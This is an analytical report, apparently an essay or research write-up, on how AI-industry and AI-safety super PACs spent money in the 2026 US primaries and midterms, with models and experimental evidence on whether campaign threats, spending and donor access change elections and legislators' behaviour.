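The lower figures add up to the $27 million that Rogelberg describes as spending in a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI. That description is misleading because Larsen works at neither company, Anthropic had barred the use of its own gift in elections, and DREAM NYC's two largest backers included an OpenAI employee. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million.

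The estimates for Jobs and Democracy PAC are harder to reconcile. Citation Needed counts $13.2 million, while CNBC's later analysis, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, gives about $15 million. The lower figure seems safer. Late filings could explain the difference, but the total in Sledge's analysis of federal records, published at the end of October, leaves only about $13 million for the PAC.

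Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 34, and several other candidates split the rest, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Other reports put Bores at 35 percent.

The attack advertisements may have beaten Bores. He lost by only four or five points, so they wouldn't have needed to sway many voters. But his side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

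**Lasher might have won anyway.** The retiring incumbent and the governor supported him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed him with at least $10 million. On Kalshi, a betting market, his chance of winning was already 61 percent when Leading the Future entered the race in November.

**The attacks may have helped Bores.** In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved. Encode sponsored California's frontier AI law and has an interest in calling the attacks a failure. The network's opposition brought Bores favourable national coverage and helped attract the money spent supporting him. His chance on Kalshi rose from 10 to 31 percent. An April poll had him nine points behind, but polls in May had him either ahead or within four points.

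The second and third explanations fit the evidence better than the first, and both could be true. But the betting odds don't prove a backlash. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 to 68 percent, as bettors lost confidence in the rest of the field. A little-known candidate would normally gain support during a campaign anyway, especially with $19 million behind him. Nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the money they provoked.

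Even if Leading the Future did defeat Bores, it gained little by getting Lasher instead. Lasher supports a national moratorium on new data centres and limits on government use of AI, and he said on election night that he wouldn't take his cues from either "big AI company". Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result. Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress thinks both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians, which could have worked whichever of the two men won.

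### Illinois, North Carolina and Texas

No other primary attracted this much AI money, and the two networks mostly avoided each other. In Illinois, Leading the Future supported two former Democratic members of Congress running for open, safe seats near Chicago. It spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry's Dark Money*. Both had similar advertisements, but only Bean won.

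Bean also had help unrelated to AI. A group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC spent $9.8 million on her and one other Illinois candidate, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), and cryptocurrency groups supported her too. Leading the Future's advertising may therefore have made no difference, even though the group could claim her as a success.

Public First had one of its more plausible successes in North Carolina. Representative Valerie Foushee won her primary narrowly, so the $1.6 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent for her could have changed the result, though the margin alone doesn't prove it. Unlike Bores, she was an incumbent, and her defeat would have deprived the network of an established contact at the head of the House Democratic AI Commission.

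On the Republican side, Leading the Future ran a six-figure campaign for Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded House primary in the same state.

In Texas, Leading the Future spent a combined $1.4 million on four Republican candidates, all of whom won or reached a runoff. One was Chris Gober, a former lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC who was running for an open seat. American Mission paid about $372,000 to air an ad for him, according to figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact reported by the Texas Tribune. Public First's Republican arm spent about as much on one Texas candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, as Leading the Future spent on all four of its candidates.

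### Open seats, incumbents and likely winners

The industry side spent more early in the year. In about April, Transformer's tracker showed $8.15 million from the industry side and $3.56 million from the safety side. By late June the safety side was ahead, mainly because of the money for Bores.

The final totals depend on which groups researchers count. Sledge puts the two networks' primary spending at $50.7 million, which matches the sum of $27.4 million for Leading the Future, from UA.News's summary of TechCrunch, and $23.3 million for Public First, from Citation Needed. CNBC's later figures add up to $58.1 million, including $32.1 million for the safety side. The safety figure probably includes committees outside Public First, such as the two smaller ones that supported Bores.

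Sledge finds that the two networks spent most of their primary money on races with an uncertain outcome. He attributes much of that pattern to the Bores race, which by his figures received 42 percent of their primary spending. Elsewhere the networks more often backed favourites, and Kovacevich says they usually supported incumbents.

No source divides all the spending between incumbents and candidates for open seats, but some of the larger contests show the mix:

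| Candidate | Reported spending in support | Position before the primary | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | $1.4 million, Leading the Future | Former member, open seat | Lost |
| Melissa Bean | $1.1 million, Leading the Future | Former member, open seat | Won |
| Ritchie Torres | $982,000, Leading the Future | Incumbent | Won |
| Aaron Flint | $877,000, Leading the Future | Trump's endorsement | Won by 30 points |
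| Valerie Foushee | $1.6 million, Public First | Incumbent | Won narrowly |
| Celeste Maloy | $1 million, Public First | Incumbent in a redrawn district | Won |

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, in which it backed Bores. Many of the networks' candidates were incumbents or had Trump's endorsement, so these records are weak evidence of the networks' power.

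The Bores race fits the group-centred theory well, because the seat was open and safe, both networks cared about Bores's record, and one was willing to back an underdog. The support for Torres and Obernolte also partly fits, because both had worked on AI bills, but as incumbents they were already in a position to help.

The theory that donors back candidates who share their positions fits Kevin Hern less well. Hern, an Oklahoma congressman running for an open Senate seat, was the frontrunner and had Trump's endorsement. Leading the Future included him in its $2 million for Senate candidates, and Public First's Republican arm spent $808,000 on him. He may hold some views that both networks like, such as support for limits on chip exports, but they disagree on preemption, so his position on it can't explain why both backed him. More likely, at least one of them expected him to win and wanted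 a good relationship with a new senator.

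## Threats, scorecards and pledges as means of discipline

Few members of Congress faced an AI network's attack advertisements in 2026, but they could all see how Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores. Campaign-finance records don't capture a legislator's decision to drop a bill because she fears similar attacks.

### How unspent money can buy support

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, Chamon and Kaplan (2013) begin by asking why interest groups give so little. By a government estimate, the American sugar industry gained over $1 billion from federal subsidies and trade barriers in 1998. Its political action committees (PACs), which give directly to candidates, contributed $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. If that money bought the policy, the industry paid less than 0.2 percent of what it received.

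In one model of campaign contributions, interest groups influence candidates partly through threats. Two candidates compete for a seat, and a group wants a narrow policy that voters mildly dislike. Supporting the policy loses a candidate votes, while campaign money wins them. The group announces in advance what it will pay each candidate depending on what both of them do, so a candidate who refuses to help may find that the group funds her opponent.

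Suppose the group offers the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give $10,000 to the opponent of anyone who refuses. If the stronger candidate refuses, she loses $2,000 and her opponent gains $10,000, so she will give as much support as a plain gift of $12,000 would buy. The weaker candidate's opponent already receives $2,000. If he refuses, she will receive $10,000 instead, so he gives $8,000 worth of support. When both candidates comply, campaign records show only the $2,000 contribution.

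With no gift at all, the threat would get $10,000 worth of support from each candidate. The gift therefore moves support from the weaker candidate to the stronger one without changing the total, which helps the group only if the stronger candidate is likely enough to win. For a small gift, the condition is

v × (2p − 1) > 1

where p is the stronger candidate's chance of winning, and v is how much the group values each dollar's worth of support. If v is 5, the gift pays only when p is above 0.6. In a closer race, the group gets support from both candidates and spends nothing.

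The model predicts that narrow interests will give mostly to safe winners and hardly ever to both candidates in a race. Chamon and Kaplan tested this on House elections from 1984 to 1990, counting a PAC as a narrow interest if it gave each major party at least a quarter of its money. Together, those PACs gave the average winner of a lopsided race about $182,000, in 2010 dollars, and the average candidate in a closer race $133,000. Partisan PACs gave more in closer races, averaging $161,000 per candidate, compared with $112,000 for lopsided winners. Even in the closest races, only about 7 percent of the narrow interests' money consisted of gifts to opposing candidates that cancelled out.

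Eleven of the sugar industry's 17 PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most each could give one candidate. Together, these eleven could have threatened every House winner with a $110,000 donation to an opponent. Carrying out that threat in all 435 races would have cost $48 million, forty times what the industry gave in House races. All 17 PACs had only about $800,000 in reserve, but they could use the same money to threaten every member at once, as long as few members defied them.

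This evidence is indirect. Giving to safe winners also fits Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which groups pay for access to their allies. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document, but offer the tobacco industry as an example of retaliation. In 1990, the industry's PACs divided their money almost evenly between the parties. After Democrats supported laws and lawsuits that hurt the industry, the Democrats' share fell to 21 percent by 1998, while the industry's total PAC giving grew almost fourfold.

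The model also has only one group, so no other group can defend a threatened candidate. It leaves out primaries, where groups such as the Club for Growth and MoveOn have often punished incumbents, and it assumes that candidates believe the threat.

Chamon and Kaplan expected the 2010 court rulings on independent spending to make interest groups more powerful, because the law no longer limited how much a group could threaten to spend. The largest groups might even spend less, since the threat alone could be enough.

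Leading the Future had announced more than $140 million in fundraising by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and NDTV Profit puts its spending at $54 million or more. The difference could be money that serves as a threat without being spent. But the group's three super PACs had raised only about $76 million by July, so much of the $140 million may not have been available for attacks. Legislators probably heard the larger figure, which may matter more for a threat than the amount available.

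### What one public example changes

A legislator who worries about retaliation will sponsor a bill only if

B > p × L

- B is the benefit to her of sponsoring it, including whatever satisfaction she gets from the policy.
- p is the chance that the group will target her if she does.
- L is what she loses if it targets her.

Let B = 10 and L = 100, so she will sponsor the bill as long as p is below 10 percent. She doesn't know p, but she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the group is serious about punishing sponsors, and a 25 percent chance that a serious group would pick her. She therefore estimates p at 5 percent, which makes her expected loss 5, and she sponsors the bill.

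Now the group spends millions against a sponsor in another state. She raises the first guess from 20 to 80 percent, so p becomes 20 percent and the expected loss rises to 20. She drops the bill, although nobody has contacted her. Other legislators who watched the campaign can make the same calculation, so one attack discourages many sponsors. This works even if the target wins, as long as the others think the attack did damage.

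Legislators can weaken the threat by acting together. If fifty of them sponsor a bill and an opposing group can afford to attack five, each has a 10 percent chance of being a target. The $54 million that Leading the Future spent on the whole election would have paid for only six campaigns like the one against Bores. A state legislator with one co-sponsor is much more exposed than one of many co-sponsors in Congress.

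### Crypto, Israel, guns and taxes

Four older campaigns show how well this kind of pressure has worked on other issues. They differ in what they ask of legislators and how they punish those who refuse.

| Organisation | What it watches | How it punishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairshake | Positions on cryptocurrency rules | Super PAC advertising, usually about other subjects |
| AIPAC | Positions on Israel | Super PAC advertising, mostly in Democratic primaries, and donations to opponents |
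| National Rifle Association (NRA) | Votes and questionnaire answers on guns | A low published grade, and advertising |
| Americans for Tax Reform | A signed promise to oppose tax increases | Publicity when a signer breaks it |

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, is the closest precedent. Sledge describes its method as amassing a huge fund, attacking the industry's opponents and rewarding its allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Banking Committee. Both lost. The next year, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). Eighteen Democratic senators and 102 House Democrats voted for it.

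House roll calls on two broader crypto market bills give some indication of how many of those votes came from fear of Fairshake. Seventy-one Democrats voted for the first bill in May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, and 78 voted for the second in July 2025, so his defeat probably moved few House Democrats on market rules. Some of the 71 may already have feared Fairshake because Porter had lost in March, and others may have agreed with the industry or hoped for its support.

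Senate Democrats also blocked the stablecoin bill in May 2025 and won changes before enough of them supported it, which looks like ordinary bargaining. Brown might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points. Fairshake probably helped the industry, but we can't tell from these votes whether support came from fear, agreement or the arrival of friendlier members.

AIPAC's super PAC spent about $15 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York in 2024 and more than $8 million against Cori Bush of Missouri. Both had criticised Israel, and both lost their primaries, though Bowman had also pleaded guilty to setting off a false fire alarm in a House office building, and federal prosecutors were investigating Bush's campaign spending. Fear of the super PAC is hard to detect in Congress's votes on Israel, because most members supported Israel long before it existed. By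 2026 AIPAC's name had become a liability in many Democratic primaries, and Sledge reports that the group began to conceal its election spending.

The NRA depends less on its own money. It grades legislators from A+ to F to show gun owners whom to trust, and Chamon and Kaplan suggest that a membership organisation's criticism can prompt many individual donations. In April 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, the NRA warned senators that it would count a vote on wider background checks in their grades. Polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported such checks, but the proposal got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. Many of the senators who voted no had always opposed gun control, so the grades explain only part of the result.

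Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, won reelection in 2018 even though his NRA grade had fallen from A to D after he co-wrote a 2013 proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers. In 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted for a gun law that the NRA opposed.

The Taxpayer Protection Pledge takes even less effort. Since 1986, Grover Norquist's Americans for Tax Reform has asked candidates to promise in writing to oppose tax increases, and the promise never expires. The pledge turns a complicated budget vote into a question of whether a politician kept their word. For about twenty years after 1990, almost no Republican in Congress voted to raise income taxes, although many signers would presumably have opposed increases anyway.

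In January 2013, 85 House Republicans voted for a deal that let tax rates rise for high earners. Grover Norquist said this did not break his anti-tax pledge, because the lower rates had technically expired the night before. He had good reason to be lenient, since he couldn't have punished 85 members at once.

The NRA and Norquist each judged legislators by a simple test, and a large group of voters cared about the result. AI groups have plenty of money, but it is harder for them to write a simple test. For example, a legislator might support outside audits and also want federal law to override state law, and the two networks would disagree about how to rate her.

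### Scorecards and questionnaires

Existing AI scorecards put little pressure on individual legislators. For its *Campaign AI Scorecard*, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) looked at the websites of presidential and selected Senate candidates in August 2024. A candidate whose site did not mention AI got a red light. CAIP encouraged voters to call or email those candidates, but a candidate could avoid a red light without promising anything.

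Other scorecards grade bills or states rather than legislators. The *AI Legislation Scorecard* from EPIC, a privacy research group, helps lawmakers and journalists judge the strength of bills. The American Edge Project (2026), a technology coalition that wants a single national "playbook", helped produce a scorecard that compares states on ten measures such as venture capital, data-centre jobs and legislative activity. An official might worry about a poor ranking for his state, but voters can't easily blame one legislator for it.

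Grading legislators on AI as the NRA grades them on guns would require a series of recorded votes on which they disagreed. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a freeze on state AI laws puts nearly every senator in the same category. Many bills on frontier AI have died before a floor vote, so a group would have to grade legislators on sponsorships, public statements and answers to its own questions.

In February 2026 Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. It covers transparency, children, workers, national security, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state law, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, has its own questionnaire.

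A questionnaire helps a donor select candidates before an election. It can also become a means of discipline, because the donor can later compare a candidate's written answers with their votes. Voters and rival groups could make the same comparison only if someone published the answers.

Critics of the industry have found it easier to track money than votes. Demand Progress, a progressive group, runs AI Money Watch, a site that uses federal filings to show whom Leading the Future supports and opposes. Common Dreams reported that the site covered 21 races at launch. Critics can use it to embarrass a candidate about her supporters even if she has never voted on an AI bill.

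### Pledges to refuse AI money

The organisers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, turned the same information into a pledge. Their *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to reject money from the super PAC Leading the Future. The organisers say more than 50 groups have joined them, including Indivisible and the Sunrise Movement. Signers include Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York. The campaign's description of the super PAC as a creation of "ChatGPT & Palantir" is misleading, because the PAC's large donors include individuals connected to those companies, not the companies themselves.

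Unlike Norquist's pledge, this one contains no promise about how to vote, so a signer can oppose every safety bill without breaking it. A candidate also can't stop a super PAC from advertising for her, because the spending is independent, so she can only disown it. Jack Schlossberg, one of Bores's opponents, told voters that he took no AI PAC money, although his campaign had accepted a donation from Ron Conway, a donor to the Leading the Future network.

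A stricter kind of pledge makes candidates pay when outside groups help them. In March 2026 Brad Lander, who was challenging Representative Dan Goldman in New York, signed the People's Pledge and asked Goldman to do the same. According to The American Prospect (2026), candidates who sign agree to give campaign funds to charity when outside groups advertise in their favour. They give 50 percent of the cost of the advertising if a registered PAC bought it, or 75 percent if a "dark-money" super PAC did. A $1 million campaign by a dark-money super PAC would therefore cost the candidate it helped $750,000. The pledge needs both rivals to sign, and a hostile group could in principle drain a candidate's account by advertising in her favour.

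A promise to refuse corporate PAC money is meant to reduce donors' influence, but it led one House Democrat to spend more time with individual donors. The member told NOTUS that these meetings now compete with committee work (*The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat*, 2026).

### Targets and changes of course

Guardrails Alliance, the labour-backed super PAC, announced that it would campaign against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. This gave politicians who might otherwise have welcomed the AI industry's help a reason to disown it. The group planned to spend $1.2 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, had signed the QuitGPT pledge.

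Gomez and Flint both lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Flint was a Republican in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, so his loss is weak evidence that AI money hurt him. Gomez's loss is more suggestive because his opponent was also on the left, but a democratic socialist challenging an incumbent had many other arguments against him.

Legislators who give in to a threat have little reason to admit it, since doing so would invite more threats. Speaker Joe Martin's 1947 remark about his party's donors is a rare exception. The closest case on AI is probably Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat who changed what she said about Leading the Future.

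The Leading the Future network endorsed Hoyle before her 2026 primary and spent more than $290,000 on advertisements for her. She had earlier called the White House's attempt to override state AI laws "outrageous". Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* reports that she first responded to the endorsement by saying AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people". Her spokesman said she had not sought the endorsement. Soon after Transformer asked Leading the Future for comment, her office sent a new statement saying she would not ignore industry and calling for a "broad federal framework". Her office then revised the statement several times.

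The new statement was friendlier to the network, and its timing suggests that someone in Hoyle's office worried about offending a supporter. But nobody has reported a threat, a broad federal framework doesn't have to override state law, and Hoyle did not change a vote. She had also filled in Build American AI's questionnaire, so the endorsement was less surprising than her spokesman's first comments implied.

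Other candidates made the industry's attention a campaign issue. Bores told ABC News that "a few Trump megadonors" wanted no regulation of AI. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the Illinois House, said he did not want help from a Meta-funded super PAC.

### Where threats fail

The sponsor's loss from an attack, L, is the drop in her chance of winning multiplied by the value she places on her seat. If she values the seat at 500 and an attack would lower her chance by 20 percentage points, L is 100. At a 20 percent risk of attack, her expected loss is 20, so she drops the bill because its benefit is only 10. If an ally's money limits the drop to 8 points, the expected loss is 8 and she sponsors the bill. If her seat is so safe that an attack lowers her chance by only 2 points, the expected loss is 2. If voters dislike the attacker enough, an attack could improve her chances.

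Polling suggests that AI donors could be unpopular enough to hurt the candidates they fund. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about 85 percent were concerned about AI companies and executives spending money on the midterms, while 72 percent were concerned about AIPAC's spending. Roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by AI-backed super PACs, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, co-sponsored the poll. The poll also told respondents who was paying, which is hard to notice in super PAC advertisements.

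Election results give less support to the idea that AI money ruins a candidate. Valerie Foushee and Scott Wiener both won, although Transformer reports that their opponents criticised them for accepting Public First's help. Most of the candidates backed by the industry's group, Leading the Future, also won, though many of them had safe seats.

The backlash may have had more effect on the donors. When Greg Brockman dropped his planned gift to the super PAC Leading the Future, he wrote to OpenAI employees that it "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, which quotes a New York Times report. Casar, who wanted to make the group "as toxic as AIPAC", took this as proof that progressive pressure was working. Judging from his message, Brockman seems to have been responding at least as much to his own staff, who were not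 bound by any politician's pledge.

A rival funder can change the example that other legislators see by rewarding those who sponsor AI bills. Public First began its advertising in February with support for Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI and child-safety bills. In November it helped elect Wiener, the author of California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. NDTV Profit lists both among the incoming members of the House. Their wins give state legislators a counterexample to Bores, whose loss alone might suggest that sponsoring an AI bill keeps a legislator out of Congress.

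Safe seats protect legislators from general-election threats but leave them open to attack in a primary. Sledge finds that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Chamon and Kaplan would expect a narrow interest to favour safe winners and rely on threats elsewhere. The campaign finance and industry observers Sledge interviewed explained it more simply, saying the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was.

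If an industry group stops attacking people, legislators will eventually think an attack is less likely. Some incoming committee chairs already seem undeterred. Lau and colleagues report that these chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. However, many senior Democrats are at little risk of losing their seats, and promising an investigation is easier than putting one's name on a liability bill.

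## Whether campaign money changes elections and votes

A donor's threat works only on legislators who believe campaign money can unseat them. The November 2026 midterms gave them new evidence of whether it can, though less than either AI network claimed. Even if money changes who wins, it may not change how the winners vote, and political scientists have had to study the two effects differently.

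### The November results

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates had won when NDTV Profit published its count. Two races were still uncalled, including Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the network's final win rate would be between 85 and 90 percent. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 percent) won.

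Those two spending figures add up to $117 million. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The lower total comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and covers only super PAC spending on congressional races. The $117 million probably also includes state races and advertising by the networks' nonprofits.

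Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although Leading the Future had a much higher win rate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

### Why win rates say little

A network can have a high win rate even if its money has no effect. Suppose it backs 48 candidates, of whom 40 are in safe seats with a 95 percent chance of winning each and eight have even chances. On average, 40 × 0.95 = 38 of the safe candidates and 8 × 0.5 = 4 of the others will win. That is 42 wins out of 48, about what Leading the Future achieved.

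If the network's advertisements raised each doubtful candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, the expected number of wins would rise from 42 to 42.8. Luck alone typically moves the total by about two in either direction, so nobody could detect an effect of that size from the total in one election.

A group can lose most of its races and still have a large effect. If it backs 17 underdogs and raises each one's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent, it will lose about 11 races. But it will also win two or three seats that its candidates would otherwise have lost, whereas the first network added none.

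The crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

### The races that money might have decided

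Leading the Future took part in few close general elections. It spent about $10 million after the primaries, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Sledge found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, but he published his count on 29 October, so the final share may be somewhat higher.

The largest of these bets was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whom President Trump had picked for the race. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, spent $4.8 million on her. Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but she lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline," will be the first Democrat to represent the state in the Senate in more than two decades.

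Two other Republicans, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, lost after the same Republican arm spent more than $500,000 on each. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the network supported in the primaries, won a hotly contested seat in Florida. The candidate's party predicts these four results better than the amount of AI money does.

The outcome does not show that the money was useless or that it hurt Graham. Miller and colleagues report that Building the Future entered the race in the final weeks, when a seat that had looked solidly Republican was at risk. Donors often try to rescue candidates who are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of spending and results would link more money to more defeats, even if every dollar had helped.

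Sherrod Brown's two Senate races in Ohio are a more useful comparison, because the candidate and the state stayed the same. The crypto industry spent about $40 million against him in 2024, when he lost, and $64 million in 2026, when he won. The extra $24 million mattered less than the change in the national mood, though it may still have taken some votes from him.

Prominent winners backed by Public First included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the state legislators behind California's and Colorado's AI laws. The group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised by UA.News. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign in Colorado's 8th district. Both were Democrats in an excellent year for Democrats, so their victories don't show that Public First put them in Congress.

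### What the exit polls can and can't tell

Voters had become hostile to AI by November. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities.

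We can't tell from these answers how many votes AI changed. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call AI a major factor in her vote and still have voted as she always does. The question that produced the 56 percent figure also combined AI with data centres, so people worried about their electricity bills and people worried about dangerous models would both have said yes.

The Straits Times' *US midterms* mentions several other problems for Republicans, including the rising cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party. It also shows that donors with no particular interest in AI did just as badly. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican-aligned super PAC, spent more than $558 million, and the candidates in its top five races all lost. AI may have made the swing larger in some places, but the AI networks' losses look mostly like a small part of a national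 defeat.

NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, as saying that legislators would fear voters' opinions on AI more than AI money. His side hopes for this outcome, but if legislators come to believe it, the threat of AI money weakens whether or not AI decided any races.

### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can separate the effect of an advertisement from the rest of a campaign, which election results alone can't do. In a typical experiment, a campaign picks a list of voters, contacts a random half, and later compares how the two halves voted. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 studies, most of which used this method, and added nine of their own.

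When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, the average persuasive effect was 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). By this best estimate, a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts. Kalla and Broockman think the evidence allows for at most one in 175.

Their own nine studies tested door-to-door canvassing in 2015 and 2016 with the group Working America. Canvassers asked people which issue mattered most to them and then explained how the candidates' records bore on it. The average effect on votes was again zero, even though the voters clearly heard the message and a conversation like this should persuade more people than a leaflet does.

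The two sides cancelling each other out can't explain these results, though some political scientists had argued that this makes campaigns appear weaker than they are. An opponent who doesn't know which voters the researchers assigned to each group can't direct a reply at only one group, so any effect of the original contact should remain.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effect of general-election campaigning to party labels. By the end of a campaign, voters have heard most of what they care to remember about the candidates, and few hold views that would make them abandon their party. Early advertising can persuade voters for a while. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, the average effect was 2.13 points. In the studies that measured the effect of early contact again later, the average was −0.59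 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Leading the Future could therefore have seen promising polls after an early advertisement and still gained nothing by November.

Primaries differ from general elections because every candidate has the same party label. The average effect in seven estimates from primaries was 4.51 points, with an interval from −1.40 to 10.42. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, although that interval includes zero. The three largest estimates came from a single study. The most precise of the seven was that mail moved 1.4 percent of voters, and none of them tested television.

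The uncertainty leaves it unclear whether the attacks decided the New York primary that Alex Bores lost by about five points. Each voter who switched from Bores to Micah Lasher changed the margin by two votes. If the attacks switched 1.4 percent of voters, they shifted the margin by 2.8 points. If they switched 4.5 percent, they shifted it by nine points and decided the race. The research is compatible with either figure, and it doesn't cover a contest in which the other side spent more than twice as much.

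Ballot measures also have no party label, and the evidence of an effect is firmer for them. The average effect was 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. In California in 2026, opponents of a one-time tax on billionaires outspent its supporters 250 to 1, and the measure was heading for defeat on election night, according to The Straits Times. Some of those voters would have rejected the tax anyway, but this was one of the few contests that night in which very large sums seemed to get donors what they wanted.

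Kalla and Broockman's finding of zero effect has limits that matter for super PACs. Most of the studies tested mail, phone calls and canvassing. Only two of the estimates from the last two months of general elections were for television, and neither was precise enough to rule out a one-point effect, which would be enough to decide a very close race. The experiments also don't measure the effects of money that helps a candidate enter a race, changes news coverage or brings supporters to the polls.

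Contacting voters did sometimes work in general elections, when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side spent heavily to find voters who cared about it. This exception could favour safety groups, because opposing AI rules might be such a position when most voters want more of them. But a group would have to find the voters who care and tell them about AI, and most of the networks' advertisements in 2026 were about other subjects.

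On this evidence, the networks were right to put most of their money into primaries. Their general-election spending probably persuaded very few people, whether their candidates won or lost.

### Donors and access to an office

A donor may get something from a legislator even if the money never influenced any voters. In another study, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether a donation buys a meeting.

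The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. CREDO asked for meetings with the offices of all 191 House representatives of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend. CREDO told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Since all the visitors were donors, any difference between the two groups of offices had to come from what they had been told.

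Senior officials were rarely available to ordinary constituents, but they made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew that donors were coming. Only 2.4 percent of offices that didn't know about the donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog. Even 2.4 percent of all 191 offices would be fewer than five, so the estimate depends on a small number of meetings, though chance would not easily produce such a large difference.

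The visitors had donated to campaigns, but not necessarily to that of the legislator they wanted to see. An office may have hoped for a future donation, wanted to keep one from going to an opponent, or taken the word "donor" as a sign that CREDO was serious about the bill. Under any of these explanations, a group with no donors among its members couldn't have got the same treatment.

Donors don't seem to get better access everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. The two results are compatible because officials have a legal duty to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

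None of this shows that CREDO's visitors won any votes or changed anyone's mind about the chemical. But access may help groups more when they want to block a law than when they want to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56. Supporters of a frontier AI bill therefore need every Democrat and four Republicans, while opponents can block it with 41 senators.

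### Contributions and roll calls

Legislators who took an industry's money and voted its way may have attracted the money because they already held those views. Because of this possible reverse causation, the common method of comparing donations with votes can't show on its own that money changed the votes.

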